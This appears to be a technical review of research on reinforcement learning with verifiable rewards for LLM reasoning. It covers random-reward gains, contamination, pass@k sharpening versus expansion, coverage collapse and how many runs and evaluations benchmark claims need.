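Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained with different rewards and tested on mathematics and logic. KOR-Bench is a set of reasoning tasks designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither model could complete any of its Operation questions word for word.

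| Test | Qwen: start | Correct | Random | Llama: start | Correct | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| KOR-Bench, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| KOR-Bench, Counterfactual | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 87.2 |
| BBH (multi-step reasoning) | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 32.1 |
| SynLogic (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 |

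Both models had a high pass@k on the Operation and Counterfactual tasks, and random rewards helped on both, although Llama's gain on Counterfactual was tiny. On BBH, where alignment was weak, random rewards made both models worse. Qwen's 8.7-point gain on SynLogic is an exception to the pattern. Correct rewards beat random ones in every row.

The Operation results are the best evidence that random rewards can raise scores without contamination. Qwen's score rose by 26.4 points with random rewards, and there was no sign that the questions had been in its training data.

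However, these gains may also be measured from starting scores that are too low. The 40.8% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 is close to the 40.0% that *Reasoning or Memorization?* measured with the chat template. Without the template, the same untrained model scored 67.6%, above the 57.5% it reached here after training on random rewards. Qwen's low starting score on the Operation tasks could have a similar cause, since the model solved many of them when it had several attempts, and rewarding format alone raised its score by 10.0 points.

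*Mirage or Method?* found a similar pattern for two other surprising claims, that training on a single example can match training on a whole dataset and that penalising wrong answers is enough without rewarding right ones. Both methods worked mainly on familiar tasks, though a single example usually helped on the task it came from. Ordinary training with correct rewards worked on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

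### Which explanations hold, and for which models

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best-supported explanation of the gains is that the starting score understated what the model could already do. Removing the chat template raised the untrained model's score by 21.6 points, and training on random rewards raised it by 21.4. The two figures are close partly by coincidence, and nobody has shown that the same problems account for both gains. Still, several ways of changing the prompt produced most of the improvement without any training, so the 21.4 points aren't good evidence of a new ability.

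The other explanations are compatible with this one. Clipping can push a model towards responses it already favours, and the bandit experiment is good evidence for this bias, though its size in large models is disputed. This push can strengthen habits such as formatting answers a certain way and reasoning in code. The strongest evidence for the format explanation comes from a much smaller Qwen model trained on correct rewards, so it shows what reinforcement learning can do early in a run but doesn't directly explain the random-reward result.

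The evidence that Qwen2.5's training data was contaminated with MATH-500 problems is strong, and the same is probably true of the Qwen3 base models. Contamination is a plausible but unproven explanation for the gain, and the Operation results suggest that similar gains can occur without it. Either way, a gain on MATH-500 from one of these models is weak evidence of better reasoning.

Random rewards usually do little for Llama and OLMo, so these explanations give less reason to doubt gains from correct rewards in those models. Even in Qwen models, correct rewards have an effect beyond that of random ones. The clearest case is SynLogic, where correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B from 1.5% to 42.6%, while a reward for format alone left it at 1.5%.

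Most of these experiments used short training runs on models with at most 8 billion parameters. Lambert argued in 2025 that academic work of this kind was largely about formatting, and that leading laboratories used far more computation, which could teach models new behaviour. In Du and colleagues' experiment with 2,000 additional steps, formatting improved first and correct answers became more common later, which is consistent with Lambert's argument on a small scale.

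A low starting score would inflate a gain from SFT just as easily, because imitating boxed solutions also teaches a model to box its answers. A fair test of either method gives the starting model a suitable prompt and accepts a correct answer in any reasonable format.

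## Pass@k: more reliable or more capable?

Even with a good prompt and a fair checker, a starting model may fail a problem on its first attempt and solve it on its fiftieth. If training makes the model solve that problem every time, its single-attempt success rate (pass@1) rises, but the model could already produce the solution. Researchers call this sharpening. In expansion, the model begins to solve problems that it couldn't solve before, even with many attempts. To tell the two apart, researchers usually give the starting and trained models many attempts at each problem and compare pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of *k* sampled responses.

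### How pass@k works

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, all *k* independent attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^k, so for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

Nobody knows *p* exactly. An evaluator could draw *n* samples, count the correct ones, *c*, and put *c*/*n* into the formula, but the result would be too low on average because the curve flattens as *p* grows. The standard estimator instead works out how often a random choice of *k* of the *n* samples would contain no correct one:

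pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If 3 of 256 samples are correct, the formula gives a pass@64 of 58%, while the simpler method gives 53%. When *k* equals *n*, the estimate is 1 if any sample is correct and 0 otherwise, so one lucky response can decide a problem's score.

Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

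| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 54.0% |
| 8 | 33.7% | 60.0% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| 64 | 96.2% | 60.0% |

The curves cross at 18 attempts. Someone who asks each question once is far better off with the trained model. But the trained model can no longer solve four problems that the base model could, which a pass@1 score can't show.

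### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported crossings like this in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The paper received a best paper runner-up award at the NeurIPS machine learning conference.

The mathematics experiments compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model, with versions trained using GRPO without SFT. The trained models solved more problems at small *k*, but the base models solved more once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30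 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Badly formatted answers also matter less when *k* is large. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no solved examples, and many responses were badly formatted or made no sense. With enough attempts, the models still produced correct, readable answers.

In a run of their own, they trained Qwen2.5-7B by GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

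| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the loss in pass@256 came late in training. In the first 150 steps, pass@1 on new problems more than doubled, while pass@256 fell by only 0.8 points, or about seven problems. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. The choice of algorithm also mattered early in training. PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ had pass@256 scores of 69.2% to 69.7% on the new problems, marginally above the base model. The evidence that training reduces coverage (the share of problems a model can solve given many attempts) is therefore stronger for long runs than for short ones.

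The trained model does worse than the base model at large *k* partly because its output is less varied. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was about as random as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large *k*.

Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, solved more problems than its base model at every *k*. Yue and colleagues conclude that imitating a stronger model can bring in new ways of reasoning, while reinforcement learning is limited to what the model itself writes. By this measure, SFT seems more likely than reinforcement learning to have taught something new, although the R1 reasoning it used was partly a product of reinforcement learning.

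### Updates that can't widen coverage

Reinforcement learning with small groups inherently tends to neglect the hardest problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from the slope of the pass@k formula, *k*(1 − *p*)^(k−1), which measures how much pass@k would rise with a small increase in *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A problem with one correct rollout out of eight has an estimated *p* of 0.125. At that rate, the chance that 256 attempts would all fail is about one in 700 trillion, so pass@256 has almost no room to rise.

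GRPO learns nothing from groups in which every rollout fails, so all its reward-driven updates come from problems where at least one rollout succeeds. On those problems, the updates can raise pass@1 but add almost nothing to pass@256. They can also make the model less likely to solve other problems, since it uses the same parameters for every problem.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training problems for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, its average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. A fall in pass@256 therefore isn't good evidence that the model learned nothing new.

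Some of those apparent gains are luck. Suppose a model solves a problem 0 times in 256 attempts before training and *c* times in 256 afterwards. If its true success rate hasn't changed, each success is about equally likely to occur before or after training, and the chance that all of them occur after is C(256, *c*)/C(512, *c*). That chance is 50% for one success, so a single new success is almost no evidence of expansion. It falls to 3.1% for five successes and 0.7% for seven.

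Chen and colleagues also changed which problems the model learns from. Their method skips problems that the model solves at least half the time and gives most weight to those with no correct rollouts. Training on these lowers the probability of the wrong answers, which leaves more probability for other answers. The trained model's pass@256 matched or beat the base model's on all four benchmarks. The largest gain, from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, amounts to three problems, and each method had only one training run. On single attempts, the method was somewhat less accurate than GRPO, scoring 37.1% on OlympiadBench compared with GRPO's 39.6%.

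### Longer training and harder tasks

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. They suspected that other researchers had trained on a single domain, such as mathematics, and ended their runs before the model began to explore. They trained for much longer and reported new reasoning patterns and wider coverage, mostly on tasks where the base model had rarely succeeded, but pass@k fell on some tasks.

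*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two findings by dividing training into stages. Early training concentrates probability on solutions that already work, which can narrow coverage, and prolonged training can later shift probability towards rarer ones. But duration alone can't be enough, because coverage was still falling when training ended in the runs by Yue and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. *ProRL* also reset its reference model during training, which may have mattered as much as the extra steps.

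The clearest reported case of expansion involves mazes. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports training a vision-language model to navigate them. The base model solved none of the mazes that needed at least five steps or two turns, even with up to 512 attempts. After training, the model solved about 10% of two-turn mazes.

The paper infers that the base model had no valid solutions at any sampling budget, but 512 failures on one maze show only that the true success rate is probably below 0.6%. A rise from below 0.6% to 10% is still large. The model most likely learned on shorter mazes and carried the skill over to longer ones, since a maze it never solves gives it no reward to learn from.

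### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked one uniformly at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1%, a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1024 of 64%. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a correct final number may still mean little after a thousand attempts. Checker errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If the checker had an independent 1% chance of accepting each wrong response, a problem that the model never solved would have a 92% chance of passing at least once in 256 attempts.

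Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter score, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). It uses the same estimator but counts a response as correct only if both its reasoning and its final answer are right. Because people can't check so many solutions by hand, they used an 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to check each chain several times.

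Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on the ordinary score as the number of attempts grew, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter score for the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems are newer than the base model. The base model needed only a few attempts on MATH-500 and a set of AMC competition problems, so training had less room to help there. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

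They also explain why a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with probability β, and a share *q* of the model's chains are correct. In a large GRPO group whose rewards have a standard deviation of σ, the average advantages are

correct reasoning: (1 − *q*)(α − β)/σ

flawed reasoning: −*q*(α − β)/σ

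With *q* = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the average advantage is +1.46 for correct reasoning and −0.36 for flawed reasoning. Training therefore favours correct reasoning on average as long as α is greater than β, but a particular flawed shortcut that usually gives the right number still gets a positive advantage. When Wen and colleagues repeated the training themselves, the final model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

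Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and checked the reasoning by hand. On the hardest GSM8K questions that the base model could solve, it produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25. The trained model did so for 23 of 25. On hard 2024 AIME questions, the base model had a valid chain for five of the six clear cases, and the trained model for four of six. They also found the same crossing on coding problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

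The two checks conflict less than they seem to, because Yue and colleagues asked whether at least one valid chain existed for each of a few hard questions, while Wen and colleagues estimated how often valid chains appeared across whole benchmarks. Guessing probably explains much of the base model's gain at large k on the AIME, but it can't explain the coding results. The stricter score also depends on a small judge model, which may give higher scores to the more thorough style of a trained model, although Wen and colleagues confirmed some of its verdicts on difficult problems by hand.

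### Supplying the missing solutions

If a model never solves a problem, a developer can show it a solution. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did this in three rounds for each of five models. In each round, the model first attempted every training problem 256 times. The researchers then chose ten problems it could barely solve and ten that were slightly too hard for it, had a teacher model write solutions, and fine-tuned the model on those solutions. They then trained it with GRPO on problems suited to its new level.

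Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points across the five models and three mathematics benchmarks, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. In 538 cases, a base model had failed a test problem on all 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed in 38 others that the base models had solved, which left 350 unsolved.

This is evidence that a recipe containing reinforcement learning can widen coverage, but not that reinforcement learning caused the increase, because the solutions came from a teacher through SFT. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the teacher's solutions without GRPO.

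The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models is the same DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B that Wen and colleagues used to judge competition mathematics. Before training, its pass@1 here is 0% on the 2024 AIME and 15.2% on MATH-500, and its pass@256 on the AIME is only 16.7%. A tight limit on response length or a fault in reading the answers could produce such scores. If so, some of the 226 newly solved cases may be problems on which the model learned to finish within the limit or to present its answer properly.

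### Fewer strategies, some of them new

In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley published coverage measurements for their Qwen3-14B-Base model and for Gemma-3-12B-IT, both trained on mathematics by GRPO. The most common result, especially on mathematics tests, was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task the base model rarely solves, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%.

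No simple rule predicted whether training would raise or lower coverage. On the 2025 AIME, the same training changed coverage in opposite directions for Qwen and Gemma. Adding coding problems to Qwen's training reversed the change on CodeContests, a set of programming problems.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies the Qwen model used before and after training. For each of 240 questions, they drew 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the trained model, then had a language model describe the strategy in each response. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78). Yet 487 of the trained model's 3,840 responses, or 12.7%, used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 base responses to the same question. On one coding question, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions directly,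 while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search, a much faster method.

That 12.7% is an upper limit on new strategies, because 16 responses can miss strategies the base model already uses. A strategy that it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from all 16. A second batch of 16 base responses would also contain some strategies missing from the first, and the 12.7% should be compared with the share of those.

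A rise in pass@1024 doesn't require new strategies either. Suppose only one strategy can solve a problem, it always works, and the model has a 1 in 4,000 chance of using it on each attempt. Pass@1024 for that problem is then 23%. If training makes the strategy ten times as likely, pass@1024 rises to 92%. Cheng and colleagues prove more generally that shifting probability among existing strategies can widen or narrow coverage, depending on whether training strengthens or suppresses the rare ones that hard problems need. The model does solve more BoxNet tasks in 1,024 attempts after training, but that gain could be sharpening.

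### Borrowing a few tokens

Another experiment from October 2026 suggests that a model can get most of the accuracy gain while losing less coverage. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems while a GRPO-trained version ran alongside. At the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's choice.

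| 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, alone recovered 35% of the gain.

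The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning when guided at a few points. But the borrowed tokens contributed more to the solution than their 4% share suggests, because each one influences everything the base model writes after it. The combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, almost twice the base model's 3,248.

Zhang and colleagues also tested sharpening directly, by sampling responses in proportion to the fourth power of their base-model probability. This raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, far short of the trained model's 84.4%, and gave no consistent improvement on the AIME. Reinforcement learning therefore does more than amplify the base model's most likely responses. It strengthens the responses that earn rewards, which on hard problems often aren't the most likely ones.

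### How reward can rise while the best response disappears

A theorem published in November 2026 shows that lost coverage can come from the training method itself, even without noisy samples or a faulty reward. Huang and colleagues define response coverage as the average over prompts of

1 / (probability of a best response)

which is the expected number of attempts needed to see one. Lower is better. In the ten-problem example, the base model's value is 20. The trained model's is infinite, because four problems have become impossible.

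Reinforcement learning can strengthen a common, fairly good response more than a rarer, better one, as in Shang and colleagues' analysis of reward models. Suppose a prompt has a best response with reward 1 and probability 1/6, a good one with reward 0.9 and probability 2/3, and a bad one with reward 0 and probability 1/6. If each response has its own parameter, one REINFORCE update with a step size of 1 raises the average reward from 0.767 to 0.791 but lowers the best response's probability from 16.7% to 16.5%.

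In this small example the best response eventually recovers. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which it becomes exponentially rare first. For any target gap ε of at most 1/64 between the policy's average reward and the best possible one, there is a prompt with these properties:

- The base model gives a best response at least one time in six.
- The expected reward rises throughout the early phase of training.
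- Before the policy gets within ε of the optimum for good, its coverage value grows to exp(Θ(1/√ε)), where Θ hides a constant factor.
- The number of steps needed is at least proportional to that value.

If the hidden constant were 1, seeing a best response would take about 3,000 attempts at an ε of 1/64 and 485 million at an ε of 1/400. The reward curve is nearly flat during those attempts, so a developer could easily conclude that training had finished.

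The theorem assumes a single prompt, a separate parameter for every response, exact gradients and a fixed learning rate. These assumptions rule out sampling noise and interference between problems as causes. But the theorem covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show how often real runs behave this way.

The theorem also requires rewards with more than two values. When correct answers earn 1 and all others earn 0, the expected reward on a single prompt equals the probability of a best response, so one can't rise while the other falls. The theorem therefore doesn't directly explain the experiments on mathematics problems, where the losses must come from something it leaves out, such as parameters shared between problems or chance variation in small groups of samples.

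A fixed KL penalty doesn't prevent the collapse. For the policy to get within ε of the optimum, the penalty's weight has to be about as small as ε, and a penalty that weak has no noticeable effect until the best response's probability is almost zero. Periodically resetting the reference allows the penalty to stay strong without holding the policy near the base model. For a simplified policy with frozen pretrained features, Huang and colleagues prove that versions of PPO and GRPO with such resets keep the amount of training needed in line with the base model's coverage. This may explain why *ProRL*, which used resets, found expansion in long runs, though nobody has yet shown that the resets were the cause.

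### Is one success in 1,024 a capability?

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, given enough attempts. "Solvable" therefore needs a stated number of attempts, since a problem can count as newly solvable after training at 256 attempts but not at 10,000. The result also depends on the sampling settings. Most of these experiments used a temperature of 0.6 and discarded the least likely tokens at each step, up to 5% of the total probability. A solution that depends on a discarded token can't appear at any *k*, but a slight increase in that token's probability could make the solution possible.

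One correct answer in 1,024 attempts is useful only if someone can recognise it. A developer with a proof checker such as Lean can generate 1,024 proofs and keep the one that passes, though this takes a lot of compute. A patient asking a medical question has no such check and will almost certainly get one of the 1,023 wrong answers. Making a rare success reliable is therefore a large practical gain, even if it adds nothing to coverage.

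The distinction between reliable and capable also weakens on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Training that only made each step more reliable would look like a new capability to anyone who measured the whole task. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes a similar consensus that reinforcement learning mostly makes the base model more reliable where it already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

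Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most of it concerns mathematics problems with known answers. In 2026, leading AI systems solved open mathematical problems, which had no published solution to recall. These results show that finished systems can reach new solutions, but they don't show which stage of training made that possible, because the systems combine pretraining, several kinds of post-training and long searches. To measure how much reinforcement learning contributed, a developer would have to give the same problems to the model from just before that stage, with the same tools and checker and at least as many attempts.

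## Noise: how many runs a claim needs

Suppose a model solves nine of the 30 problems on an AIME exam before reinforcement learning and 11 afterwards, a gain of 6.7 percentage points. The original model could easily go from nine to 11 on a second run without any further training, because it samples its answers at random.

### Three sources of variation

A benchmark score can vary for three reasons. The test contains one set of questions, and another set might have been easier. The model samples its answers, so a second attempt at the same questions gives a different score. The model comes from one training run, and a second run with the same data and settings would produce a somewhat different model.

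If these three are independent, their variances add up:

variance of the score = T² + Q²/*n* + A²/(*nK*)

Here *n* is the number of questions, *K* is the number of answers sampled for each, and *p* is the model's success rate on a question. T is the standard deviation between training runs, Q is the standard deviation of *p* across questions, and A² is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) across questions.

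For example, suppose a model solves 10 of 30 questions 80% of the time and the other 20 questions 5% of the time. Its average score is then 30%, Q² is 0.125 and A² is 0.085. Suppose also that T is 2 points. The table gives each source's standard deviation in percentage points.

| Answers per question | Sampled answers | Choice of questions | Training run | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 8.6 |
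| 10 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 6.8 |

Repeating the evaluation 64 times nearly eliminates the noise from sampling answers but doesn't reduce the other two sources of noise. Using more questions would reduce the error from the choice of questions. Some of that error also cancels when two models take the same test, because harder questions lower both scores. It cancels completely only if training helps equally on every question.

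Measuring the variation between training runs requires repeating the training. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, and "averaged over ten seeds" can mean ten evaluations of one model or ten separately trained models. Ten evaluations of one model can show that it is better than its starting model, but not that the training method would produce a better model next time.

### Thirty-question tests

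In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine open models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They evaluated each model 20 times, changing only the evaluation seed. On the 2024 AIME, one question is worth 3.3 percentage points.

The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The 15-point figure probably describes the gap between the best and worst evaluations, because the standard deviation of a score based on 30 independent answers can't exceed 9.1 points. Either way, a single evaluation on this test can't distinguish models a few points apart. The paper recommends averaging at least ten evaluations.

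Averaging doesn't help if the two models were tested under different conditions. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved some models' average scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which restricts sampling to the likeliest tokens, moved them by up to 8. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning both settings for each model. That is fairer than using settings that suit only one of them, but the tuning should use problems outside the test, because the best score from 11 temperatures on the same 30 questions will be partly due to luck.

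Scores also varied with hardware. Across five computing clusters, the same model's score on the 2024 AIME differed by up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Some of this is sampling noise that remains after averaging. If single evaluations have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, averages of ten would differ by about four points between the best and worst of five identical clusters. The rest plausibly comes from rounding differences like those between a sampler and a trainer.

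The effect of the evaluation software was less clear. One model scored 26.6% with each of two popular programs, but another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. Each score is an average of only three evaluations, so the 4.5-point difference could be due to chance.

### Ten evaluations of each released model

Hochlehnert and colleagues then evaluated many published models under one standard setup, ten times each on the AIME. The table shows five that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. The ± figures are standard deviations between single evaluations.

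| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain | Standard error of the gain | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | – | – | – |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 7.6 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 8.3 | 2.6 | 8.0 |

Based on the ± figures, the standard error of DeepScaleR's gain is √((6.6² + 4.8²)/10), or 2.6 points. The gain is 3.2 times that size, and random variation in the sampled answers is very unlikely to produce a difference that large. Open-RS3's gain of one point is well within the noise.

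The paper notes that all these averages fall within the range of the starting model's single evaluations, and suggests that the methods therefore don't significantly outperform it. This is a fair warning about papers that evaluate a model once, but it is too strict for averages of ten. Elsewhere the paper accepts DeepScaleR as a robust improvement, and the case for FastCuRL is nearly as good. On MATH-500, FastCuRL scores 87.9%, DeepScaleR 87.8% and the starting model 84.9%.

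Reinforcement learning on base models gave larger gains. Oat-Zero, a model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 79.4% on MATH-500, compared with 64.3% for its base model. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored higher, at 82.9%.

These results are all for individual released models. Nobody in this study trained a model twice, so even DeepScaleR's gain shows only that this model is better than its starting model on these tests. Another run of the same recipe might have produced a smaller gain.

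### Did supervised fine-tuning hold up better?

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that SFT on reasoning written by larger models gives more reliable gains than reinforcement learning. They argue that the sharp drop in scores between the 2024 and 2025 AIME for models trained by reinforcement learning suggests overfitting to the older test. But the 2025 test was also harder for the 1.5-billion-parameter starting model, which scored 22.3% on it. Comparing each model's gain over its own starting model accounts for this difference in difficulty.

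| Model | Training | Starting model | Gain, AIME 2024 | Gain, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | RL | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Oat-Zero | RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| LIMR | RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | RL | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| s1.1 | SFT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7 | 13.7 |
| OpenThinker | SFT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 18.7 |
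| OpenThinker2 | SFT | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.7 | 33.7 |

The SFT gains did carry over, and they were often larger. Two of the four reinforcement learning gains also carried over almost completely. The two that vanished were both in models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had apparently seen some of the 2024 questions in pretraining. The pattern could therefore come from contamination or from overfitting during reinforcement learning.

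The comparison also favours SFT because SFT had much more room to improve its starting model. The SFT models learned by imitating reasoning from much stronger models, whereas DeepScaleR and its siblings started from a model that had already been trained that way. At 7 billion parameters, the corresponding starting model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scored 52.3% on the 2024 AIME before any reinforcement learning. OpenThinker2, the best of the SFT models, scored 53.0%.

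SFT gains didn't hold on every benchmark either. OpenThinker2 scored far above OpenThinker on the AIME but fell from 88.3% to 81.6% on MATH-500 and from 55.6% to 46.9% on OlympiadBench. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that the developers' announcement left out the benchmarks where scores dropped, and suspect that the developers had chosen training data to suit the ones it included.

### Reported and standardised scores

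Tu and colleagues retested three of these models, averaging 32 answers per question. Their results provide a second independent check on the models' original 2024 AIME scores.

| Model | Reported | Tu and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | 46.7 | 30.9 | 29.7 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 39.3 | 31.5 | 34.7 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.1 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| Polaris-7B | 72.6 | 66.5 | – |
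| Nemotron-Research-1.5B | 48.1 | 45.6 | – |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 78.6 | 77.3 | – |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 50.0 | 51.6 | – |

The two retests agree to within about three points, which is roughly the difference sampling noise could produce. Six of the seven reported scores are higher than the retest scores, and the seventh, for DAPO-Qwen-32B, is 1.6 points lower.

Luck in sampling answers can't plausibly explain the Open-RS3 figure of 46.7%. Even if it came from a single evaluation, it would be 3.7 standard deviations above the average Hochlehnert and colleagues found, so something else about the setup must have differed. On other benchmarks, reported scores were off in both directions. The Nemotron model's retest score was 8.7 points lower than reported on Minerva but 6.4 points higher on a set of AMC problems.

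Smaller excesses can arise without any change in setup if a team evaluates many checkpoints and reports the best score. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and a single evaluation has a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The highest of the ten scores will average 7.4 points above the true value. Verma describes a search-agent checkpoint that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500 samples.

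A simple calculation would have shown that this was an unreliable basis for choosing. When a model answers each of *n* questions once and scores near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 · √(0.25/*n*), which is 16.3 percentage points for 36 questions, 4.4 for 500 and 3.1 for 1,000.

### The number of training runs

To claim that one training method beats another, a researcher has to train several models with each and compare the average scores. If each method gets *n* runs, and scores vary between runs of the same method with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*).

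By the usual 5% standard, the observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one would clear that bar only half the time. For an 80% chance of success, the true difference Δ has to be larger by another 0.84 standard errors, or 2.80 in all. Setting Δ = 2.80 · σ√(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 · σ² / Δ²

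Verma measured a standard deviation of 5 points between training runs. With that much noise, detecting a 2-point gain takes 15.7 × 25/4 ≈ 98.1, which rounds up to 99 runs per method. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, one run per method is enough.

| Standard deviation between runs | 1-point gain | 2-point gain | 3-point gain | 5-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
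| 2 | 63 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 393 | 99 | 44 | 16 |

The entries in Table 1 assume that the researcher already knows σ. A researcher who doesn't know it needs at least two runs to see any spread, and more to estimate σ well.

Large gains take far fewer runs to establish. Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, two runs per method are enough for a 15-point gain. *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used three runs per method to compare its method with GRPO. Three runs are enough to reliably detect a gain of about 2.3 standard deviations, which could be one point or 11, depending on the size of the standard deviation.

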